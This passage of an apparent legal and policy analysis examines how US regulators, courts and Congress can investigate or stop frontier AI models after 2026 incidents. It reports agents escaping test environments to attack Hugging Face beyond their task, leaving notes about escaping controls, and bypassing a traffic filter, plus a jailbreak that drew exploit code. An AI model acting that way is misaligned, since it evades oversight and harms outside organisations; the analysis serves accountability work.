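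Section 5 can also apply to a company that made no promises. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Careless containment of agents might be unfair under this test, but the FTC would have to show an injury to consumers, and most of the known damage in 2026 was to other organisations' computers.

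### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. In each demand, which was more than 50 pages long, the FTC requested documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The marketing material matters because a deception case depends on comparing a company's claims with its conduct.

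The commission then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands. Testimony under these demands goes to the commission's own staff, although CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* had suggested that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress.

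Anthropic warned prospective investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). As of 4 November, the date of that article, the FTC had taken no formal action against either company and had not said when the testimony would take place. The FTC can close an investigation without bringing a case.

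FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September, according to Infobae, that companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause, and that logs showed the systems had followed instructions and had not acted on their own. His description of the logs doesn't fit the Hugging Face breach well. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though their instructions limited them to the specified flaw and they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Ferguson could still be right about responsibility, since OpenAI built and launched the agents either way. But a company that believes its agents only did what they were told will respond by changing their instructions, which might not solve the problem.

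*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR. Including METR could bring out useful evidence, such as the longer private report that METR and Redwood gave OpenAI. It could also make invited investigations rarer, because a developer may hesitate to show an evaluator its worst transcripts if the government can later demand the evaluator's notes.

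The public may see little of what the FTC collects. The commission usually keeps its investigations confidential, and federal law exempts documents obtained through these demands from public records requests. A complaint or settlement would describe the conduct the FTC considers illegal, but it wouldn't have to explain the technical causes of an escape.

### State attorneys general and criminal investigators

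Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and attorneys general can typically demand documents and testimony before deciding whether to sue. A company can ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand. These powers predate frontier AI, so a state can use them without passing an AI safety law.

In early August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Such a letter doesn't force a company to hand over its records, but a company that destroys them after receiving it risks penalties in a later lawsuit. On 24 August, Alabama, one of the 15, announced its own investigation of OpenAI and Sam Altman in a press release (Priest, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam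 Altman*).

California opened a formal investigation of the breach in September and served a subpoena around the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. Attorney General Rob Bonta said developers must make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks "during model testing and development" or afterwards. The state's emergency office had decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the breach, but Bonta can still investigate it. California's Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that violate almost any other law, so he isn't limited to the state's AI statute.

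State inquiries can also cover matters unrelated to escaped agents. In June, another group of states, including New York and Colorado, had subpoenaed OpenAI about user data, the safety of minors and advertising, according to The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*.

Attorneys general have strong powers, but their priorities can change with an election. Iowa's Brenna Bird leads the group of 15, which also includes Texas, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Democrats won the attorney general's office in both states in November. The new officials could continue the inquiry, widen it or let it lapse.

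Less is public about any criminal investigation. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and The Record reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A complaint doesn't prove that the FBI opened a case, but the bureau usually neither confirms nor denies its investigations, so there could be one that isn't public. CISA doesn't investigate crimes, but it helps victims and issues warnings about attacks, and it could have examined the breach for those purposes.

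### What Congress can demand

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. From January he will be in the minority, whose members can write to companies and question witnesses but generally can't issue subpoenas on their own.

The incoming Democratic majority has promised many subpoenas. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked on election night that the country would "need to plant new forests" for them. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want oversight to cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Democrats have not settled who would lead that oversight. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take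 over part of their work.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to assess the causes of AI failures quickly, using members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. A caucus is an informal group and has no subpoena power, so it depends on what those contacts choose to share.

A congressional committee can subpoena a company's documents and require its executives to testify under oath. The subpoena must serve a legislative purpose, such as deciding whether to require isolated test networks. Congress has long claimed that it can disregard attorney-client privilege, so a committee might try to get the work that CrowdStrike did for OpenAI's lawyers. Committees can also publish their findings and use a hearing to make a chief executive explain a decision that no investigator was allowed to examine.

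Enforcing a subpoena is harder than issuing one. If a witness refuses to comply, the House or Senate can vote to hold the person in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, but the department can decline to prosecute. Congress can also ask a court to enforce the subpoena, which may take months or years. Individual witnesses can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. Even with full cooperation, a committee can't fine a developer or order it to repair a test environment.

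Committees would also have trouble using the evidence. The transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed were often millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and three specialists needed OpenAI's own models to get through them. A committee with a handful of technology staff, or an attorney general's consumer office, could win a legal fight for the same records and still be unable to understand them.

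### What an accident board does differently

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency with about 400 employees, investigates aircraft crashes in the United States. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which makes and enforces the safety rules. NTSB staff can inspect the site, test the wreckage, copy records and issue subpoenas. The airline and the manufacturer usually supply engineers and technical knowledge, but they may not send lawyers to represent them in the investigation. The board alone determines the probable cause.

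The board publishes its findings and recommends changes, which the government must answer but needn't accept. It doesn't punish anyone. By law, a plaintiff can't use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but may prove the same facts in other ways. These limits give a mechanic who made a mistake somewhat less reason to hide it.

| Inquiry | Who starts it | Power to compel evidence | Who controls publication | Main purpose |
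|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI, by invitation | None | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions | Explain the agents' behaviour |
| FTC | The commission | Yes, through a court if the company refuses | The commission, which keeps most evidence confidential | Enforce section 5 |
| State attorney general | The attorney general | Yes, through a court if the company refuses | The attorney general | Enforce state law |
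| Congressional committee | Usually the chair or the majority | Yes, but enforcement can be slow | The committee | Inform legislation and oversee the government |
| NTSB, for transport | The board | Yes | The board | Find the cause and prevent a repeat |

The United States briefly had something similar for computer attacks. President Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order led to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts within the Department of Homeland Security. Its best-known report, from 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft cooperated with the review, and the report made the company's failures public.

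But the board couldn't compel evidence, and its members had other full-time jobs, some at companies that competed with those under review. In January 2025, while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks, the Trump administration dismissed all its members, which effectively ended it. The administration didn't need a vote in Congress because the board had never been established by statute.

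### Would an AI accident board work?

The best argument for an AI board is that several developers have had similar failures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had escaped from tests. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents also improvised message boards, but their agreement didn't let them examine whether the Hugging Face breach was part of a wider pattern. A permanent body could compare cases from rival companies, keep a model locked away for experiments, and tell every developer what to fix. The LessWrong reader proposed that Congress require access like the NTSB's for incidents above a set severity. That would remove the August inquiry's greatest weakness, its need for OpenAI's permission.

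Developers would worry about secrecy, because a serious investigation would involve training methods that competitors want to see and software flaws that criminals could use. OpenAI removed details from the METR and Redwood report to protect its intellectual property, and some of those removals were probably reasonable. An AI board could partly address this concern by following aviation practice. The NTSB is not allowed to release cockpit voice recordings, but it can publish the relevant parts of a transcript. The board could similarly publish only the relevant parts of agents' reasoning, with its own staff deciding what was relevant.

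Finding investigators would be more difficult. Few people can trace an agent's behaviour back to its training, and many of them work for the developers or have ties to them. A board that recruited only people without ties to the industry might lack the skills, while one that borrowed staff from the industry would repeat the problem of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board could start with perhaps 20 or 30 permanent staff and investigate only cases in which a model entered an outsider's computers. This would be expensive by the standards of the Commerce Department's small testing centre, but would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

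Critics could also say that another agency could add to the demands on a developer while its engineers are still trying to contain a breach. OpenAI already faces questions from the FTC and several states, and the Super Intelligence Force wants reports as well. A statute could reduce this burden by deciding which agency's investigation takes priority. The NTSB's investigations generally take priority over those of other federal agencies, though the FBI can take the lead if a crash appears to be a deliberate crime. No agency has that priority for AI, so OpenAI may have to give the same records to several sets of lawyers, none of whom has to tell other developers what went wrong.

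## Stopping or restricting a dangerous system

An investigation can take months, but someone may need to stop a dangerous model the same day. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their own work several times. The federal government forced a released model offline once, in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after the model launched.

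### The developers' own pauses

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause, announced on 18 August, lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare the company's latest models for deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

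A wider pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet traffic and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other tool-using runs of its most capable models, including training and testing. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The same month, it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

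Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August, after disclosing that its models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. It halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Each company decided for itself when to resume, and no law gave an outsider a say. But these pauses also covered models still in training, which the government may not know exist. Other authorities have much less reach:

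| Authority | Could it stop a release tomorrow? | Could it withdraw a released model? | Has it done so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes, if the model runs only on servers it controls | It has paused training and shelved a release |
| Commerce Department, under export law | Probably, at least for some weeks | Probably, with the same limit | Yes, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| President, under the Defense Production Act | Doubtful | Doubtful | No known case |
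| President, under emergency economic powers | Doubtful for a release to Americans | Doubtful for American users | No known case |
| Pentagon, as a customer | No | Only from its own work and its contractors' work for it | Yes, Anthropic's Claude |
| FTC or a state attorney general | Only if a judge agrees | Only if a judge agrees | No known case involving a frontier model |

### Why Anthropic switched off Fable 5

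On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found the jailbreak that led to the June controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recounts that one official told Axios the administration had asked the company to pause the release, without success. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

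At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

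On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. The final letter reserves Commerce's right to reconsider if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

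Sacks and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a "cyber weapon" usable. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also flags harmless programming requests more often.

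Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the controls. But Anthropic has a stake in the matter, and the government's evidence isn't public. Officials could reasonably argue that when someone finds a jailbreak within days of a launch, a short suspension is safer than waiting to see whether it leads to worse ones, though that argument supports a few days of checking better than 18 days.

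In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, testified to a House committee about the decision. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. No other departments had reviewed the decision, and he said the law didn't require them to.

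### Whether export law allows this

Congress and the Commerce Department designed export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale.

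The first of Lutnick's two legal grounds was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Four House members, two from each party, asked in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process.

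The second ground was a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this risk some factual basis. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

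Both grounds also require an export, or something the law treats as one, but Fable 5's users never receive its weights. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that export controls didn't cover remote use of cloud software, as long as the user received no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

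Commerce could reply that access can gradually give the technology away. A rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reverse-engineering ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but Commerce's rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

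In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government and finds its legal framework plausible on its face. He suggests that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. That theory would support controls on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

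A court would probably uphold a licence requirement for giving a foreign national the weights, since anyone who has the weights has the working technology. It would be less likely to uphold a ban on ordinary use. No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

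The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the main statute used to challenge federal agencies, so a developer contesting a future order would have to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security. Commerce could therefore use a weak legal theory to stop a model immediately and keep it offline for weeks before a judge ruled.

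The power still has a practical limit, because a developer that verified nationality could continue to serve American citizens and permanent residents. It would have to keep its foreign engineers away from the model or get licences for them. Americans lost access under the June letter only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users.

The threat alone may influence other companies. OpenAI agreed to the administration's limits on GPT-5.6 while the controls were in force. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't use the process in Executive Order 14409. The order states that it does not make pre-clearance compulsory, but a developer that declines to take part now has to consider what happened to Fable 5.

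In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government lacks proportionate remedies for cases like this. Officials could, for example, have required Anthropic to block some security functions until it repaired the filter, leaving the rest of Fable 5 available. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

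### The Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make industry supply the military. If the president finds it necessary for national defence, the government can require a company to accept its contracts and fill them first. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

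The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to stopping the release of a model. Officials might order a data centre to give its computers to a defence project, which could indirectly halt a developer's training run. An order forbidding a developer to release a finished model would be harder to defend, because it would keep a product off the market rather than secure a supply. A judge would probably ask whether the act's allocation power extends that far and, as in the steel seizure case of 1952, whether Congress had given the president this authority in another statute. President Biden used the act to demand test results, which is closer to its established power to collect information about industry.

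The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so an order barring companies from serving named foreign adversaries would have a precedent. The act would be much harder to use against an American company serving American customers.

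The act also bars controls on "informational materials", a limit called the Berman Amendment. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that limit when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer would argue that a model's answers are informational materials too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act doesn't authorise tariffs, so a president who claims a new power under it can expect close scrutiny from the courts.

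### Asking a judge for an injunction

The FTC can ask a federal court for a temporary order when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking, or is about to break, a law the commission enforces. A judge can act within days if the evidence is strong. State attorneys general can make similar requests in state courts, usually under consumer protection law.

These laws were designed to protect consumers, so the official would have to connect the danger to deception, an unfair practice or another violation. Suppose a developer tells hospitals that its agent can't leave their networks, although its own tests show that it can. The FTC would have a good argument for stopping sales until the developer fixed the agent or corrected the claim. If the developer honestly described the danger and released the agent anyway, the FTC would need to show a likely injury to consumers, and a judge might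 find the possibility of a catastrophe too speculative.

The FTC has restricted AI products through settlements. In 2021 the photo company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance in its stores for five years. Both companies agreed to the terms, so neither case shows how quickly the commission could win against a company that resisted. Their systems were also much simpler than a frontier developer's.

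An injunction is slower and less certain than a Commerce letter. But the developer would normally have a chance to answer the evidence before a neutral judge, which Anthropic didn't have on 12 June.

### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

The government can also refuse to buy a model. In early 2026, the Pentagon went further and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The dispute was about terms of use, and the Pentagon had not found that Claude was too unsafe for the public. The department was using Claude under a special policy and in September 2025 insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". In Anthropic's account, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

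On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk. The government also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Hegseth made two formal designations under different procurement statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

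In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment because it wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising the government. She saw no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and she called the government's record "slim".

The other challenge went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. The majority had no reason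 to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems to fit the purpose of a supply-chain law better, because a buyer can read an open restriction before signing, while hidden sabotage may appear only in use. The majority can reply that a model that doesn't carry out an order in combat fails the military even if its maker gave warning.

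The surviving designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bars contractors from using it in their work for the department. It doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree, but the court had not yet decided.

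Procurement power can deprive a developer of a large customer, but it can't keep a model from the public. Anthropic launched Fable 5 three months after the designations. The case may also discourage safeguards, because on the majority's reading a developer can become a supply-chain risk by openly limiting what its model will do.

### When publishing a model counts as speech

Judge Lin's ruling concerned the rule that the government can't retaliate against a company for its opinions. An order against publishing a model raises a different First Amendment problem, prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before it reaches an audience. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would damage national security.

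Federal appeals courts have also held that computer code can be speech. A developer could argue that model weights are similar to code, that researchers learn from studying them, and that the government cannot ban their publication any more than it can ban the publication of a chemistry textbook.

The government would reply that people download weights to run them, not to read them. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that the program was partly speech but found that the order targeted what the program did. Under that approach, the government must show a substantial interest and avoid restricting much more speech than necessary. The government might lawfully stop the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons, while leaving the developer free to discuss the model and criticise the decision.

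The closest comparison is probably a dispute over files for 3-D-printed guns. The State Department told the company Defense Distributed that it might need approval under export rules to post the files online, and the company sued. In 2016 an appeals court left the restriction in place for the time being without deciding the free speech question. The government later stopped regulating the files under those rules and asked a Texas court to dismiss the remaining claims as moot (US District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, 2023). The Legion case over Fable 5 also ended without an answer, because the government had withdrawn the disputed rule.

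The First Amendment objection is strongest when a developer publishes weights for anyone to study, and weaker when it sells access to a model on its own servers. Procedure matters in both cases. The Supreme Court has required film censors, for example, to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a judge. A letter with no stated reason or criteria would be hard to defend by that standard, but a law with written criteria, a short deadline and a hearing would have a better chance.

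### Why nobody can recall open weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because customers used it through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot switch off private copies, because people can run them without connecting to the developer.

A judge could order American websites to delete a dangerous model's files, which would slow new downloads. The order wouldn't remove copies that people already had, and foreign websites could keep offering the files. The developer could publish a safer version or withdraw the model's licence, but a criminal would keep using the old version. Cloud companies can refuse to run a model known to be dangerous, which helps more with very large models than with those that fit on an ordinary computer.

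An export order, the government's quickest tool, might have to come before the developer publishes the model's weights, because Commerce's rules generally exempt published software. After publication, the government can mainly help possible victims prepare, for example by repairing software flaws that the model can find.

American authorities have even less control over models published abroad. They had no power to stop the release of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that the Commerce Department's testing centre assessed in July. Anthropic says that another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found and write the same exploit demonstration. If so, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 under the June order, but attackers could still use Kimi K2.7 for the task that had worried officials.

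The suspension may lead some customers to switch to open-weight models. Lawfare reports that Palantir, an American defence contractor, has urged customers around the world to use them so they can "control their fate". A company that follows this advice won't lose its model because of a letter from Commerce, but nobody will be able to switch the model off if it turns out to be dangerous.

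## The courts: who pays and who can be prosecuted

Courts mostly deal with harm after it happens. They can order a company to compensate its victims, make it hand over internal documents during a lawsuit, and punish people or companies for crimes. By early December 2026, a nonprofit and two states had gone to court over break-ins by OpenAI's agents. As far as public reporting shows, no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable, and no prosecutor had charged anyone.

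### What the federal hacking law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, passed in 1986, is the main federal law against hacking. It covers nearly every computer connected to the internet, including many abroad. According to the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, prosecutors have to prove a different state of mind for each crime:

- **Taking information.** The offender intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information.
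- **Fraud.** The offender accesses a computer knowingly and with intent to defraud, and obtains something of value.
- **Sending harmful code.** The offender knowingly transmits a program or command and intentionally causes damage.
- **Causing damage through a break-in.** The offender intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The penalties are higher if they cause the damage recklessly.

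A first offence of taking information usually carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial gain or the information was worth more than $5,000.

*AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's note to clients (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), argues that a company could be liable under the recklessness provision. It might be reckless to switch off a powerful model's safeguards, tell it to exploit software and leave it a route to the internet. But in the statute, recklessness applies only to the damage. The prosecutor must first show that someone intentionally accessed the computer, and carelessly letting an agent escape doesn't meet that condition.

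### Who "intentionally" broke into Hugging Face?

The agents acted deliberately in the everyday sense. They chose a target, used stolen credentials and in some cases recognised that the attack was outside their task. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the same acts by a human would probably fall under the federal law. But the law's definition of a person covers individuals, companies and any "legal or other entity", and software has no legal existence of its own and can't pay a fine or go to prison. A prosecutor would therefore have to charge a human or a company.

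An engineer who told agents to attack Hugging Face would clearly be guilty. The engineers who launched OpenAI's test gave the agents other targets, in an environment that was supposed to be closed. They didn't intend the agents to get into Hugging Face, so they would have a good defence.

Those who favour prosecution point to the Morris worm of 1988. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why OpenAI shouldn't face charges and how the breach differs from that case. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released an experimental program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he hadn't meant to cause damage. The difference is that Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers without permission. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 ruling that allowed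 a claim against Porsche over a remote update that allegedly damaged cars, but Porsche had also meant to send the update to those cars.

A stronger argument would rely on what OpenAI's staff knew. Under a doctrine called wilful blindness, courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, a test the Supreme Court stated in 2011. OpenAI's staff resumed hacking tests in July despite the earlier warning signs, but they had investigated the alerts, so they seem to have misjudged the danger rather than avoided learning about it. Internal emails could show otherwise.

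A company can be guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If no employee intended the access, prosecutors might try to combine what several people knew, but courts are reluctant to attribute to a company an intention that no employee had. Prosecutors could also argue that a company should be liable for its AI agents' actions as it is for its employees'. A judge would probably leave that decision to Congress, because courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

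This result leaves a real gap, because a company could reduce its criminal risk by delegating more work to machines. Mishcon de Reya, writing about Britain's equivalent law, asks whether it should be an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. American food law already goes further and allows executives to be convicted without proof of intent. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse. The hacking law has no similar rule for executives.

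A conviction over the Hugging Face incident therefore seems unlikely on the public evidence. A developer that repeated the mistake now would face a greater risk of conviction. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) says that intent is hardest to prove when the developer could not have anticipated the agent's conduct, but that earlier incidents, ignored warnings or disabled safeguards could change the analysis.

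Using AI is not a defence in itself. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that logged into Amazon customers' accounts with their consent and shopped for them. A judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims because it had expressly told Perplexity to stop. Perplexity calls this an "alarming expansion" of the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). The judge's injunction was on hold in July while an appeals court considered the case. Even if Amazon wins, the ruling would be of limited help against a developer whose agent went somewhere nobody intended, because Perplexity sent its agent to Amazon on purpose.

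### Section 4 of Executive Order 14409

The June order that created the voluntary testing scheme also tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization" (section 4, as printed in the Federal Register). The section names the hacking law and statutes on identity fraud and wire fraud. It also mentions people who use AI agents to illegally obtain data that someone then uses for an unlawful purpose.

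The order's wording covers a criminal who uses an AI model to attack a bank. It covers a developer whose own agent broke into a system only if the developer has already violated one of those statutes, because a president can't remove a requirement that Congress wrote into a crime. The order changes which cases prosecutors pursue first but doesn't change the definition of the crime, so Cohen and colleagues overstate its effect when they suggest that it and the summer's breaches expose companies to liability that didn't exist a few months earlier. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) advises companies that deploy agents to limit the agents' permissions and keep logs, which is still sensible if prosecutors are looking for such cases.

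### Suing under the hacking law

Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they show one of five kinds of harm, such as physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, or losses of at least $5,000 within a year. These losses include the cost of responding to the attack, assessing the damage and restoring data, and income lost while a service was down. A few days of work by security specialists can cost more than $5,000, so Hugging Face would probably meet the threshold easily. A plaintiff who relies only on the $5,000 threshold can recover only economic damages, which exclude compensation for harms such as distress.

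The lawsuit must begin within two years of the act or of the discovery of the damage. Hugging Face has until about July 2028 to sue, though it has indicated that it won't.

A civil plaintiff needs less proof than a prosecutor but still has to show that the defendant violated the act, so the problem of intent remains. The act also bars civil claims for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware", so a victim can't sue a developer under the act for training a model carelessly. The bar doesn't cover claims under other laws, and the victim can still sue for negligence under state law.

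### Negligence, one element at a time

Negligence doesn't require intent. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* says it fits the Hugging Face breach better than the hacking law does, because OpenAI chose to disable safeguards and ran capable models in an environment that failed to contain them. The plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damages.

Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking ability. The agent gets through a badly configured firewall and wipes the delivery records of a small haulage company that has never dealt with the developer.

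**Duty.** The haulage company must show that the developer owed it a duty of care. California law generally requires everyone to take ordinary care not to injure others. The developer created the risk, which makes a duty easier to establish. It might argue that it couldn't have foreseen harm to a distant stranger, but that argument weakens as incidents become more frequent, as legal experts pointed out in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

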